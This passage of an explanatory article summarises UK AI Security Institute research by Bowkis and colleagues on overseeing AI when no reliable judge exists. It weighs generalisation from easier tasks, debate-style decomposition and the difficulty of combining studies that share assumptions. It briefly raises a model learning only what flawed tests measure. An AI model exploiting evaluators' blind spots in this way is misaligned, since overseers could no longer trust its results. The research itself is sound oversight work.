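All of these remedies need a person or system to recognize the error eventually, but some tasks have no reliable judge at any stage. Bowkis and colleagues, at the UK AI Security Institute, give the example of deciding how much an experiment on one AI model reveals about the safety of another. They expect that better training for judges, clearer interfaces and structured discussion among experts would help with such tasks but wouldn't be enough. They consider two other routes and have doubts about both.

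One change is to train the AI system on easier tasks and rely on the skill to carry over to harder ones, which is called generalization. For example, a developer might want a system to design an experiment that reveals whether a model is honest. Nobody can grade such a design reliably, so the developer could train the system to predict the results of existing honesty tests, which are already known. The skills look similar, and a system that predicts the results well may have learned something about what makes models honest.

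The model may have learned only what the existing tests measure, including the tests' mistakes. The developer can't easily check whether this has happened, because that would mean grading the hard task itself. They need either a theory that can predict when skills carry over or a better way to judge the hard task, which is the problem they started with.

The best argument for this route is that models have become good at some things that no automatic test can score, such as writing. Bowkis and colleagues reply that people can judge writing fairly well, so human feedback may explain the improvement. The improvement is therefore weak evidence about tasks that people judge badly.

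The second route is decomposition, which breaks a hard judgment into smaller ones. In debate, for example, a person might be able to reject a long argument by judging the single point on which it depends. Decomposition works if people can judge the pieces more reliably than the whole. In safety research, some pieces may be just as contentious as the whole, such as how relevant a particular experiment is. The researchers suggest trying the method on questions that experts can answer and other people can't, then using the experts' answers to check whether it helped.

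Even if people judge every piece correctly, they still have to combine their judgments. Ten studies that all find a new model safe are much weaker evidence if they rest on the same doubtful assumption, just as extra raters add little when they miss the same errors. Bowkis and colleagues think existing methods have no good way to handle this, because the people combining the studies often won't know which assumptions the studies share.
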